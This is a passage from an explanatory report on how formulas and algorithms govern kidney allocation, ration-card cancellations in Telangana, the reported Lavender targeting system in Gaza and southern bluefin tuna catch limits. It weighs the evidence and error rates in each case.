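They attribute the rise partly to two reforms. Regulators had begun to hold the procurement organisations accountable for how many of the organs they recovered reached a patient, which gave the organisations a reason to place a kidney quickly with anyone who would take it. The 2021 change to the geographic rules also made offers more complicated to arrange.

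The Health Resources and Services Administration, the federal agency that oversees the network, had been pressing it about the practice since August 2024. On 10 July 2025 the head of the agency's transplant branch ordered the network to form a group to address the practice. OPTN's *Allocation Out of Sequence (AOOS)* gives the government's legal position that a federal rule lets transplant centres give an organ to a different patient if it would otherwise go to waste, but does not let procurement organisations skip the list. The network plans to require a documented reason whenever someone records a skipped patient under the code "other".

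In August 2025 the government announced a public dashboard that tracks skipped patients. Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network* reports that the dashboard showed patients being skipped in 15.2 percent of allocations across all organs in June 2025. That was lower than in 2024 but still about 15 times the 2019 rate.

### Does skipping save kidneys?

Defenders of the practice say it prevents waste. Cautious transplant centres turn down imperfect kidneys, each refusal takes time, and a kidney deteriorates outside the body. An organisation that goes straight to a willing centre may save a kidney that would otherwise be thrown away, so that someone benefits, even if it is not the person who should have received it.

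National totals cannot show how skipping affects the number of unused kidneys. The network points out that more organs went unused as skipping increased, but both could have risen for the same reason, such as the complications of the 2021 rules. Axios reports that fewer kidneys went unused in 2025, when skipping seems to have declined. But the number of deceased kidney donors also fell that year, from 15,937 to 15,274, and surgeons may be less choosy when there are fewer kidneys.

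Yu and colleagues found a better test by looking at 4,313 donors who had one kidney transplanted in the proper order and the other out of sequence. A donor's two kidneys are usually of similar quality, so if poor quality had forced the organisations to go out of sequence, they should have had trouble placing both.

| | Kidney that followed the list | Kidney that skipped it |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient's median place on the list | 9 | 462 |
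| Median hours in cold storage | 19.4 | 24.1 |
| Median years on dialysis, among recipients who had started it | 4.7 | 2.7 |
| Recipients who had not yet needed dialysis | 10% | 17% |
| Black recipients | 40% | 32% |
| Recipients with private insurance | 23% | 29% |

For these pairs, the organisations also began to skip patients much earlier in the list, typically at about the 28th place in 2024, compared with the 393rd in 2020. They seldom placed the second kidney with the centre that had accepted the first, although that centre had shown it would take organs from that donor. The kidneys placed by skipping patients travelled further and spent longer in storage, and neither they nor their recipients survived significantly longer.

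The people who gained from skipping had spent less time on dialysis, and fewer of them were Black. Skipping therefore worked against both the waiting-time rule of 2014 and the correction for race. An extra 1.7 years of waiting time does not help a Black patient if the kidney goes to a centre that can give it to anyone it chooses.

This is strong evidence that many of the skipped kidneys were not hard to place, but it does not refute the whole defence. The study includes only transplanted kidneys, so it cannot show how many would otherwise have gone unused. A centre that has taken one doubtful kidney may not want a second. One kidney of a pair can also be damaged or awkwardly shaped, which the national data do not record. In these pairs, 58 percent of the kidneys that skipped the list were right kidneys, which suggests that such differences sometimes mattered. Another 2,745 donors had both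 kidneys transplanted out of sequence. By 2024 those kidneys were somewhat lower in quality, so the defence is more plausible for them.

It is hard to find out why individual kidneys were allocated out of order. Parajuli, Leverson and colleagues (2026), in *Recipient Selection and Outcomes After Out‐of‐Sequence Kidney Allocation*, studied transplants at the University of Wisconsin and had no standardised data on the reasons. The network had spent a decade debating the ranking, and a separate body audited the results every year. Yet a procurement organisation could abandon the ranking at any point, with no agreed standard for when it should. Oversight also needed to cover the people who could set the ranking aside.

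A ban on all skipping could waste kidneys if the organisations are even partly right. In January 2026 the network's group outlined a compromise, according to OPTN (2026). Kidneys that met set criteria for being hard to place would enter a faster process in which several centres could consider them at once, but the final choice would still follow the ranking. Every offer would leave a time-stamped electronic record, and auditors would check the organisations routinely. These concepts still needed legal review and public comment.

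A sample compliance report from OPTN compares an organisation's rates of skipped patients and unused organs with the national rates. Regulators need both because judging an organisation only by unused organs would give it a reason to skip patients, while judging it only by skipping would let it follow the list until the kidney was no longer fit to transplant.

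## Food: ration cards cancelled by data matching in Telangana

Telangana, an Indian state with more than 30 million people, uses a computer system called Samagra Vedika to assess whether households are too well off for subsidised food. The system joins as many as 30 government databases and must first work out which records belong to which person, whereas the rankings for livers and kidneys use each patient's own medical record. If it links a poor family to a stranger's car, the family can lose its subsidised rice.

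Journalists from Al Jazeera and The Reporters' Collective, an Indian investigative group, spent a year studying such systems and reported their findings on Telangana in *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (Pulitzer Center, 2024). Between 2014 and 2019, the state cancelled more than 1.86 million ration cards and rejected 142,086 new applications, all without notice. The state first claimed that everyone it had removed was a fraud, but the journalists found that several thousand of these decisions were wrong.

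### How a family acquires someone else's car

A family in Telangana qualifies for a ration card if its income is below 150,000 rupees a year (about 1,800 dollars) in the countryside or 200,000 rupees in a city. It also must not own a four-wheeled vehicle or a business such as a shop, and no member may have a regular job. Officials used to check this by visiting homes and inspecting documents. They can use Aadhaar, India's biometric identity number, to confirm who an applicant is, but not what they own.

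Samagra Vedika began in 2016 as a tool for the Hyderabad police to profile people of interest. The state tried it on ration cards the same year and was using it for most welfare schemes by 2018.

The system uses a technique called entity resolution, which Amnesty International (2024) explains. The software estimates how likely two records are to describe the same person, because clerks spell names differently and shorten addresses, and a search for identical entries would miss many true matches. Telangana had more than 380 million records, which make about 72 quadrillion possible pairs, so the software first sorts similar records into groups and compares only those within a group. It scores each pair on details such as name and address, treats pairs that pass a chosen threshold as matches, and combines the matching records into one profile.

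Bismillah Bee, a 67-year-old widow in Hyderabad, was married to a rickshaw puller named Syed Ali. Samagra Vedika matched him with Syed Hyder Ali, who owned a car.

The real scoring rule is secret, but an invented one shows how this can happen. Suppose the score is the average of two numbers: the share of words the two names have in common, and 1 if the addresses are in the same neighbourhood or 0 if they aren't. "Syed Ali" and "Syed Hyder Ali" have two words out of three in common. If the men lived in the same neighbourhood, they would score (0.67 + 1) ÷ 2, or about 0.83. With a threshold of 0.8, the software would treat them as one man who owns a car. A threshold of 0.9 would keep them apart, but it would also miss a real car owner who left out his middle name when he applied for rations. A date of birth could show whether two records belong to the same person, but only some of the databases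 contain one.

One member's car disqualifies the whole family, so larger households run a greater risk of being wrongly disqualified. If each person has a 0.1 percent chance of a false match, a household of 13, like Bee's, has about a 1.3 percent chance of at least one.

### Why a small error rate can produce mostly wrong results

The state has said that it links a vehicle or house to the wrong person in less than five percent of cases, and that it has corrected most of those errors. We can't work out from that rate alone how many of the flagged families are entitled to food, because that also depends on how many families in the database are not entitled.

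In an invented example, a system checks 10 million households, of which 1 percent are not entitled to rations. It flags 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. That makes 90,000 correct flags and 99,000 wrong ones, so most of the flagged households should have kept their rations, even though the system classified 98.9 percent of all households correctly. The next table keeps the same error rates and changes only the share of households that are not entitled.

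| Households not entitled | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flagged households that are entitled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90,000 | 99,000 | 52% |
| 6% | 540,000 | 94,000 | 15% |
| 20% | 1,800,000 | 80,000 | 4% |

The first two rows are close to recent estimates for India as a whole. ThePrint reports that about 6 percent of the country's 192 million ration cards belong to ineligible households. Most of these households pay income tax, and only 1.75 million cards, or 0.9 percent of the total, are listed as belonging to four-wheeler owners. Because car owners are so rare among poor families, even a low error rate in a search for them can produce more false matches than true ones.

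Something like the first row happened to pensioners in Haryana, a state in northern India with its own family database. The Reporters' Collective says the chief minister admitted that 44,050 (70 percent) of the 63,353 pensioners removed through the database were eligible. The database listed thousands of living people as dead. One of them, a 102-year-old man, staged a wedding procession in September 2022 to prove he was alive.

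### What the recheck found

In April 2022 the Supreme Court ordered Telangana to check the cancelled cards in the field. By July, the last month for which the journalists found figures, 491,899 families had applied for a recheck. The state had processed 205,734 applications and approved 15,471.

The journalists conclude that the state had wrongly rejected at least 7.5 percent of the cards. But that figure is the share of processed applications that succeeded, and it leaves out roughly three-quarters of the families who lost cards. Those who knew they owned a car had little reason to apply, which would make the true share lower. Others may have moved away or never heard about the recheck, and some of them were probably entitled to cards. The number of approvals is a firmer finding. If the remaining applications succeeded at the same rate, about 37,000 families would have got their cards back.

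The low approval rate also somewhat supports the state's case. If the rechecks were sound, more than nine in ten applicants did not qualify, a far better result than in the invented example with rare targets. But the totals do not show how many homes officials visited or whether they consulted Samagra Vedika again.

We can't blame Samagra Vedika for every cancelled card. The count starts in 2014, two years before the state began to use the system for food. In 2020, the state told the Telangana High Court that it had cancelled 1,861,171 cards, mostly because they were "bogus" or "duplicate", The Caravan reports. It had found these after adding Aadhaar numbers to the ration database. The published figures don't separate cards cancelled through checks for duplicates from those cancelled through checks for wealth.

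### Bismillah Bee's application

Bee lives with 12 relatives in a three-room house and earns money by peeling garlic. Her old card had let her and her husband buy up to 12 kilograms of rice at one rupee a kilogram, when the market price was about 40 rupees. The state cancelled it in 2016, left her application for a new one undecided for four years, and then refused it because of the car. The false match explains the refusal, but not necessarily the cancellation. Her husband was dying of mouth cancer at the time.

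 The cancer killed him later in 2021.

With help from ASEEM, a local non-profit, Bee obtained the car's registration number and traced its real owner. Officials accepted that the algorithm had made an error, but then refused her for a new reason. They said her family's income was too high, which the journalists say was untrue. In January 2024 she was still waiting, more than seven years after she lost her card.

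Officials were supposed to prevent this. Telangana still required physical checks, but Bee said that nobody came to her house. Officials had to give reasons and evidence to reject the system's result but not to accept it, so accepting it was easier. Officials in several departments and states told The Reporters' Collective that they relied on the algorithm because "people lie and hide their wealth". Officials who distrust applicants and can blame the software for a refusal have little reason to investigate further.

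### Who has to prove it

S. Q. Masood, an activist who works with ASEEM, went to court on behalf of the excluded families. The High Court dismissed his petition because the Covid lockdown had ended. On appeal, in *S Q Masood versus State of Telangana & Ors* (2022), the Supreme Court of India ordered a field check of all the cards that Telangana had cancelled under national directives of 2016. It also told the state's most senior civil servant to explain what checks officials had made before cancelling them.

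Siasat.com's *Supreme Court expresses displeasure over Telangana govt’s cancelling 19 lakh ration cards* describes the hearing on the 1.9 million (19 lakh) cancelled cards. The state's lawyer said that a "system check" had identified the bogus cards and that families could apply again. Justice Nageswara Rao replied, "First you cancel the cards and now you say apply again." He asked whether the state had told anyone which of the 17 possible grounds for cancellation applied to them. Justice Gavai compared the procedure to holding a trial after the conviction. The judges treated subsidised food as a statutory right, and their order does not mention any general right against automated decisions.

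Families who were given no notice could first learn of a cancellation at the ration shop. Ali Bin Hussain, another Hyderabad resident, told The Caravan that in 2019 the fingerprint reader at his shop recognised none of his family of six. After they had tried repeatedly, the dealer told them the state had cancelled their card.

Families know what they own and some of them hide it, which is a reason to make them prove their case, but a family without a car can hardly prove that it has none. The record that could clear Bee was in a government database, and she needed a non-profit's help to find it. If the state had sent her the registration number before refusing her, someone might have found the mistake within days.

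Stopping food before a check also risks more harm than continuing it during one. If food continues, the state gives some rations to people who should not have them. At the prices in Bee's case, the subsidy on 12 kilograms of rice was worth 468 rupees, or less than six dollars. An entitled family whose food stops first goes without until it wins its case, and sometimes for longer. In November 2023 the High Court found two women eligible, but they had to wait until the state next issued new cards.

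The matching is too unreliable to justify cancelling ration cards by itself, but if officials had to check first, it could still be a good guide to which homes to visit. In the invented example, they would visit 189,000 flagged homes instead of 10 million, and nearly half the visits would find a household that was not entitled, compared with one in a hundred if they visited homes at random.

### The state's defence

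Jayesh Ranjan, the senior official in Telangana's IT department, told the journalists that the old inspections depended on officials' discretion and led to corruption. He said several departments had tested Samagra Vedika on samples and found it highly accurate. In South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024), he said the system now filtered out up to 95 percent of spurious applications, up from 84 percent, and that officials made individual checks when it missed a genuine claimant. He also said Al Jazeera had found "a single case" of wrongful exclusion. The state's own recheck had already approved 15,471 applications.

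Findings by India's national auditor, the CAG, also support the general idea of data matching. Its *Implementation of Aasara Pensions as a DBT Scheme* criticises the failure to check Telangana's pensions against vehicle and land records, because officials could not reliably identify who qualified. Masood himself has asked the state to compare its ration lists with other databases, but he also wants people to check the results and tell rejected applicants why they failed.

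Posidex Technologies, which developed Samagra Vedika, says the system can save a state a few hundred crore rupees (several billion) a year, but neither the company nor the state has published data to support this. A total based on cancelled cards would also count rice withheld from entitled families as a saving. Amnesty International points out that a state that has paid for such a system needs to find enough fraud to justify the cost. This gives the state a reason to set a low threshold, which catches more fraud but also flags more innocent families.

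Outsiders have not been able to test the software. The state refused to release the source code because Posidex had "rights over" it. An official offered a reporter a demonstration but showed her only a fast slide show, which she could not record or copy. In 2023 Amnesty International tried to test EntityMatch, the company's general-purpose product, with made-up records, but gave up because access cost too much.

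### More cards and wider matching

Telangana has issued 1,632,810 new ration cards since January 2025, covering 6.1 million people, according to Hindustan Times' *Telangana CM Reddy launches smart ration cards for 10.5 million families*. The New Indian Express' *Telangana to distribute 1.05 crore laminated ration cards from Independence Day* reports that 10.5 million of the state's 11.7 million families now have a card. Many wrongly excluded families have probably regained their rations through the new cards, but these totals do not distinguish them from first-time applicants.

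South First's *Rights organisations want Telangana to drop ‘illegal’ unified card plan* (2026) reports that in July 2026 ASEEM and the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, were still asking the state to carry out the Supreme Court's directions. They also opposed the chief minister's order for a single card holding each resident's complete welfare profile, with an AI system to keep the profiles current and eliminate "human interface" in welfare. Under one proposal, death certificates would go straight to the pensions database so that the state could remove the pensioner's name. If the software matched a certificate to the wrong person, Telangana could stop a living person's pension, as Haryana did.

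Amnesty International lists similar projects in Haryana, Tamil Nadu, Karnataka, and Jammu and Kashmir. Haryana deleted 1.34 million ration cards in 2025, more than twice as many as any other state, according to Hindustan Times' *Haryana deletes 27 lakh ration cards in four years*. The national government did not break down the reasons by state, so it is unclear how many of these deletions resulted from the family database.

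The national government now runs its own data matching. The Department of Food and Public Distribution's *Aadhaar Based e-KYC* (2025) describes a "Rightful Targeting Dashboard" that flags suspect cases for states to verify on the ground before they delete anyone. Business Standard's *Deletion of ineligible names opens room for 30 mn more ration cards* reports that by June 2026 the dashboard had flagged 85.1 million beneficiaries and the states had removed 22.1 million. Some states had yet to finish checking, so the gap between these figures is not an error rate. The food minister said the removals made room for nearly 30 million new cards. This is a better argument for the removals than saving money, since an ineligible household may be taking a place that a poor one needs.

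Under the dashboard system, a check is supposed to come before anyone loses food. In a separate drive, the government will disable inactive cards first and then give holders three months to prove their eligibility through an electronic identity check, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre to disable 15.8 million ‘inactive’ ration cards from October* (2026). Many unused cards may belong to people who have died or no longer need the food, but others could belong to people who stopped going to the shop because its machine could not read their fingerprints.

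## Killing: the Lavender target list in Gaza

Unlike the mistaken cancellation of a ration card, a strike on the wrong person cannot be undone. In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that the Israeli army had used a program called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants, who could then be bombed in their homes. The army denies having a kill list. It describes Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence and says that people decide on every target.

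Yuval Abraham's *'Lavender'* (2024) relies on anonymous accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and used AI to find targets. Fortune (2024) reports that +972 shared these accounts with the Guardian, so the Guardian's coverage does not independently confirm them.

### What the officers described

On 7 October 2023, militants led by Hamas killed around 1,200 people in Israel and abducted 240. In earlier wars, the officers said, the army had bombed only senior commanders in their homes. For each one, an officer had to gather evidence of his rank, find his address and establish when he was home, which was feasible for a few dozen names. After the attack, the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target, whatever his rank. It had not routinely tracked the junior members, so it turned to software to find them.

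The software therefore made it practical to carry out a new policy that people had chosen. It did not replace careful human decisions about junior militants, because the army had not previously made any.

According to the officers, Lavender's developers gave it information about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. The program identified characteristics these men shared and looked for the same characteristics in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It then rated almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant.

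The officers did not list the characteristics, but the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, had suggested some for a similar machine in a book he published under a pen name in 2021. They included sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. If Lavender used signs like these, the war made them less reliable. Almost everyone in Gaza had to move, and one officer said Palestinians change phones "all the time" during a war.

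About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender was right about 90 percent of them. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's list without examining the intelligence behind each name. B., a senior officer, said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, only to make sure that the target was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their military wings. Another program, Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a listed man entered his family's home.

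The officers also described limits on how many civilians a strike could kill. The limit for a junior militant was 15 or 20 during the first weeks, although B. said it fell to five for a time and then rose again. For some senior commanders it was more than 100. Peter Gersten, an American general who helped run the campaign against Islamic State, says in a fuller copy of the article in the AI Incident Database that his forces' limit for a low-level commander was typically zero.

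Some of these claims have more support than others.

| Reported claim | Number of officers |
|---|---|
| Lavender marked about 37,000 people | Four |
| The army used only unguided bombs on junior targets | Three |
| A strike on a junior target could kill up to 15 or 20 civilians | Two, who gave different limits |
| An officer spent about 20 seconds on each name | One |
| The army lowered the required rating when it ran short of targets | One |

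The officers also disagreed about timing. One of them, E., said the army bombed junior militants on a large scale only in the first week or two of the war and stopped mainly to save bombs. But the army reportedly did not approve automatic use of the list until about two weeks into the war, and another officer said it began tracking everyone on the list a few weeks later. If E. is right, officers could bomb large numbers of people based on Lavender's ratings for only a very short time. The officers said that by April 2024 the army had stopped producing junior targets in bulk, partly because of American pressure.

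### The Israeli military's account

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) published their fullest explanation in June 2024 and last updated it on 19 October 2026. In it, the IDF says it is "completely false" that its systems select targets autonomously or that it uses them to attack people in breach of international law.

On this account, Lavender is a general-purpose database that links existing intelligence about members of armed groups. Staff regularly update it and verify the data. It is not a list of people the army may attack, and an analyst cannot treat someone as a target just because he is in it.

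Under the army's procedures, a trained analyst must examine the intelligence independently and decide whether the person meets the legal definition of a target. An authorised intelligence officer must then approve the analyst's conclusion. A separate group of specialists considers the proposed strike, and an operational commander decides whether to carry it out. The commander must weigh the military advantage against the expected harm to civilians for each strike, and cannot approve strikes by category.

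The army argues that its tools reduce mistakes by helping analysts find relevant information in very large amounts of data. It says that Hamas has tens of thousands of militants and hides them among civilians. In its reply to the Guardian, the army added that it chooses weapons on humanitarian as well as military grounds, and that most of the weapons it uses are precision-guided. It rejected "any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes".

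### Where the accounts agree and conflict

Both sides accept that Lavender exists, that it combines intelligence about suspected militants in Gaza, and that analysts use it when looking for people to attack. Neither describes it as a weapon that fires by itself. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024), a legal commentary, notes that the army does not appear to deny using digital technology to find targets on a large scale.

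Part of the dispute could arise because the army mostly describes what its procedures require, while the officers describe what they did. An army can require analysts to investigate every name and still, under pressure, let them skip the investigation.

The army told the Guardian that it has no AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. But in 2023 the head of Unit 8200's data science centre, "Colonel Yoav", told an audience in Tel Aviv about a system that found "dangerous people" by their resemblance to known militants. He said the army had first used it in May 2021. His published remarks do not name Lavender, and he insisted that people made the final decisions. The remarks are good evidence that the army had such a tool, but not that officers followed its results without checking them.

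The army could settle much of this by releasing the results of its accuracy tests and its records of how analysts reviewed the names. Its explanation contains no error rate, threshold or review time.

### What the reported figures would imply

If a tenth of the names were wrong, a list of 37,000 contained 3,700 people who were not militants. A sample can only estimate the error rate. If staff had found 30 mistakes in a sample of 300 names, for example, the true rate could plausibly have been from 7 to 14 percent, or about 2,600 to 5,200 people. Nobody outside the army knows how many of the people on the list it attacked, so these figures are not estimates of deaths.

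A bigger problem is the staff's definition of a correct answer. Abraham reports they checked for "affiliation with Hamas", which also governed Gaza and employed police and civil defence workers. If the staff counted police officers as correct, more than a tenth of the people on the list were not fighters. An officer who worked with Lavender's developers said they had trained it partly on employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. People checking the list manually would miss this fault if they used the same loose definition.

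As with Telangana's search for car owners, a small error rate across a whole population can produce many false matches. If Lavender wrongly marked 3,700 civilians, for example, it would still have left more than 99.8 percent of Gaza's civilians off the list.

In 20 seconds, an officer can hear whether the person using a phone sounds like a man, which would catch a phone that a militant had given to his wife. But B. said that most mistakes happened when a militant gave his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. The check could not catch those mistakes, or cases where a man had the same name and nickname as a militant. To catch them, an officer would have to find out who was now using the phone and whether that person belonged to an armed group.

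At 20 seconds a name, 100 officers could check 37,000 names in about two hours, whereas spending an hour on each would take them 46 eight-hour days. The officers said that the army expected them to treat the output as an order, which is more deliberate than automation bias.

B. defended the statistical approach, saying he trusted it more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and that the machine "did it coldly". This is a serious argument, since grief and anger can distort how people judge evidence. But people still decided how many civilians a strike could kill, and anger may have influenced those decisions. D., another of the officers, thought the policy was permissive enough to have "an element of revenge".

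*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, adds that there was no sign of a process for correcting the model while the army was using it. Without one, an officer who discovered that a man had been carrying his brother's phone could save that man but not stop the model from repeating the mistake.

### How the threshold changes the number of people at risk

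Someone has to decide how high a person's rating, from 1 to 100, must be to make them a target. Colonel Yoav described this step in his lecture: "We rank the results and determine the threshold." The next table uses invented figures to show what happens when an army lowers the threshold.

| Lowest rating on the list | People listed | Militants | Civilians | Share who are civilians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
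| 90 | 5,000 | 4,850 | 150 | 3% |
| 80 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 70 | 20,000 | 14,000 | 6,000 | 30% |

Lowering the threshold from 80 to 70 doubles the length of the list but multiplies the number of civilians on it by six, because half of the 10,000 people it adds are civilians. An army that had tested its system at 80 might go on believing that nine names in ten were right, even though only half of the added names were.

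B. said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that superiors were shouting at officers to find more. He also said that the list peaked at 37,000 names, and that its length varied with how broadly the army defined a Hamas operative. When the definition was broad, the list included police officers and civil defence workers. If the army took its sample when the threshold was higher, the estimate of 3,700 wrong names is too low.

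With more data, an army could learn how many civilians each threshold would put on the list. How many it should accept to reach one more militant is a moral and legal judgement that data cannot settle. A program could apply a threshold automatically, but someone would still have to choose the number or the formula for setting it.

Senior commanders may not always have made this decision. One officer said he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. Looking back, he thought it was a serious decision.

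### Distinction and proportionality

Under international humanitarian law, attackers must distinguish civilians from people they may lawfully target. The IDF's definition of a lawful human target covers members of an organised armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, and anyone taking a direct part in hostilities. A high rating shows only that someone resembles such people. A militant's brother may speak to the same people as the militant every day and still be a civilian.

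An attack on a lawful target is still disproportionate if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Commanders have to judge this from the information they have before the strike, so a bad outcome does not by itself prove that they broke the law. They must also take feasible precautions to protect civilians, for example by choosing a smaller bomb or a time when the target's family is out.

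The law does not set a number of civilians who may die for each militant, because killing one person can bring a much greater advantage than killing another. An army could still set a limit of 15 if commanders weighed each strike below it. The officers described some checks, since B. said that permission to bomb depended on an examination of the expected civilian harm. But two of the officers said that nobody weighed the value of a particular junior militant against the people likely to die with him. If that is true, the army broke its own rule against judging strikes by category.

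Uncertainty about the target should also affect the calculation. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that a man is a militant and an 80 percent chance that he is at home. If the two are independent, the chance of killing a militant is only 72 percent, while his family faces the same danger whether or not he is there. Abraham reports that on several occasions the target was not in the house when the bomb fell.

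Limiting the civilian deaths allowed in each strike also does little to limit the total. If the army had attacked all 37,000 people and killed 15 civilians each time, it would have killed 555,000 civilians, almost a quarter of Gaza's population. The actual death toll was far lower, but not because of the limit on each strike.

### Why nobody on the list could challenge it

Sarah Meredith could at least find out how age affected her place on the British liver list, and Bismillah Bee eventually traced the car because of which her family had lost its food, but a man whom Lavender wrongly marked would not know he was on a list. If the army warned him so that he could object, it would also be warning real militants, who would hide. He had no court or appeal panel where he could explain that his phone used to belong to someone else.

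An army can investigate a strike afterwards, and the IDF says it examines exceptional incidents thoroughly. An investigation may help relatives or prevent another mistake, but it comes too late for the person who was killed. The army itself must therefore catch any mistake before the strike, without hearing from the person targeted, who would know most about it. A 20-second review is much harder to defend here than it would be for a decision that someone could appeal.

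It is also unclear who should answer for such a mistake. Under the army's procedures, an operational commander approves the strike, but that commander may rely on a developer's definition of a militant, another officer's choice of threshold and an analyst's brief check. Philosophers who write about responsibility gaps worry about harms of this kind.

### Later reporting and the UN talks

Later reporting has added detail but has not resolved the main dispute. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined Israel's digital tools, drawing partly on material that the army had put online, apparently by mistake, which included personal data about Gaza's residents. According to Noon Post, a news site, the Guardian reported in March 2025 that Unit 8200 had built a language model similar to ChatGPT from large quantities of Palestinian text and audio. An analyst could ask such a model who had spoken angrily about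 the army in a particular area. The answer would be even weaker evidence of membership in an armed group than the signs that Lavender reportedly used, since many people who are angry about an army never fight it.

Governments have meanwhile been discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. *A News' Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’? (2026)* explains that once a person activates such a weapon, it uses its sensors to choose what to attack without anyone approving the strike. The person may not know in advance who or what it will hit.

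On 4 September 2026 a group of government experts agreed on what an international instrument could contain but did not say whether it should be legally binding, according to *Prompt Media's ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială (2026)*. Campaigners wanted the treaty's review conference in November to open negotiations on a binding protocol. In *Human Rights Watch's Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat (2026)*, they proposed a one-year deadline and blamed earlier delays on states that had exploited the consensus rule.

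The conference ended early on 21 November without opening those negotiations. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed them. *Los Angeles Times' Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots (2026)* reports that governments agreed only to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028. *CNA's States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028 (2026)* attributes the weaker outcome to opposition from large arms producers, including the United States, Russia and Israel.

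The experts can now draft an instrument and recommend whether to make it binding, according to *A News' UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation (2026)*. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity, since 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had supported negotiations the month before. The Red Cross committee wants to ban autonomous weapons that directly target people or behave unpredictably, and restrict the rest.

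Even that ban might not cover Lavender. Prompt Media classes it as a tool that helps people identify targets, which is different from a weapon that attacks without human intervention. The officers said someone approved each name, if only after listening to a voice for a few seconds. To prevent that kind of approval, a treaty would have to specify what a person must check before a strike, even when a system only recommends targets.

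## Stewardship: the formula that sets the catch of southern bluefin tuna

The countries that fish for southern bluefin tuna have written down what a person must check before acting on the formula that sets their total catch. Governments have not agreed on such checks for an army acting on a machine's list of targets. The Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT), through which the fishing countries manage the stock, adopted its first formula in 2011, when it estimated the spawning stock at 3 to 7 percent of its original size. The stock has since recovered considerably, and the permitted catch has more than doubled.

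CCSBT's *Resolution on the Adoption of a Management Procedure* (2011) requires the Commission to base the catch on the formula's result unless the Commission has relevant information that the formula leaves out.

### Quarrels and hidden catches

Fleets have fished southern bluefin heavily since the 1950s. Most of the fish they catch are too young to breed, and the fish don't reach peak fertility until about age 17. A shortage of young tuna may therefore take 10 to 15 years to show up in the spawning stock.

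The Commission's three original members, Australia, Japan and New Zealand, first limited their catches in the 1980s, after catches had fallen by almost two-thirds. According to *Resource allocation in transboundary tuna fisheries*, members then negotiated national shares every year without principles agreed in advance. In the late 1990s Japan proposed a joint programme of experimental fishing. Serdy writes that when Australia and New Zealand refused, Japan began its own programme and exceeded its last agreed allocation, and the other two took legal action.

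CCSBT says the deadlock arose because members disagreed about how many tuna there were and how to find out, and had no agreed way to turn scientific advice into a quota.

Much of the catch was also missing from the records. The Commission's scientists correct their data for unreported catches in every year from 1989 to 2005. For 1994, they assume one group of longline vessels, which trail lines carrying thousands of baited hooks, caught 2.66 times as much as it reported.

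Unreported catches remove fish beyond the quota and distort the evidence about how many are left. Scientists judge abundance partly by the number of tuna caught per 1,000 hooks. If a crew catches ten tuna and reports six, the sea looks emptier than it is. But if the crew also hides some of the hooks it used, the catch rate may still be right. The scientists assume that a quarter of the unreported fish came from reported hooks, a share nobody can check now, and this raises the 1994 catch rate by 44 percent.

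Very few young tuna joined the stock between 1999 and 2002. The scientists called for substantial cuts in 2006 and again in 2009, and the catch limit for 2010 and 2011 was 9,449 tonnes a year.

### The rule in its simplest form

*AMPLE* defines a management procedure as the data to collect, a method for estimating the state of the stock, and a rule that turns the estimate into a catch. Managers agree on all three together in advance, so they no longer have to bargain over the catch each time.

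A very simple rule changes the catch in proportion to the trend in an index of abundance:

next catch = current catch × (1 + response factor × yearly trend)

Suppose the current catch is 10,000 tonnes, the index is falling by 4 percent a year and the response factor is 2. The next catch is 10,000 × (1 − 2 × 0.04), or 9,200 tonnes. With a response factor of 5 it would be 8,000 tonnes. The larger factor protects a shrinking stock sooner, but it also increases the effect of errors. If the stock is stable and the index fell because of a bad survey, the larger factor makes the fleet give up 2,000 tonnes unnecessarily, rather than 800.

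The Commission's first rule, the Bali Procedure, used catch rates and an aerial survey of young tuna to set the catch for three years at a time. No change could be smaller than 100 tonnes or larger than 3,000. After the first period, the scientists ran the calculation a year ahead so that fleets could prepare. The aim was a 70 percent chance of rebuilding the spawning stock to 20 percent of its original size by 2035.

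### The Cape Town Procedure

In 2015 the Commission decided to cancel the aerial survey, which left the Bali Procedure without one of its inputs. The Commission adopted a replacement, the Cape Town Procedure, in 2019 and has used it to set catches from 2021 onward. The new rule combines three kinds of evidence and aims for a 50 percent chance of reaching 30 percent of the original stock by 2035, while keeping the old aim as well.

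The first is the number of two-year-olds. Scientists take a small piece of tissue from thousands of live fish, then release the fish. A year later they sample the catch of three-year-olds and look for matching DNA. If they took tissue from T fish, sampled S and found R matches, they estimate the number of two-year-olds as T × S ÷ R. In 2016 they took tissue from 2,952 fish, sampled 15,389 and found 20 matches, which gives an estimate of 2.27 million.

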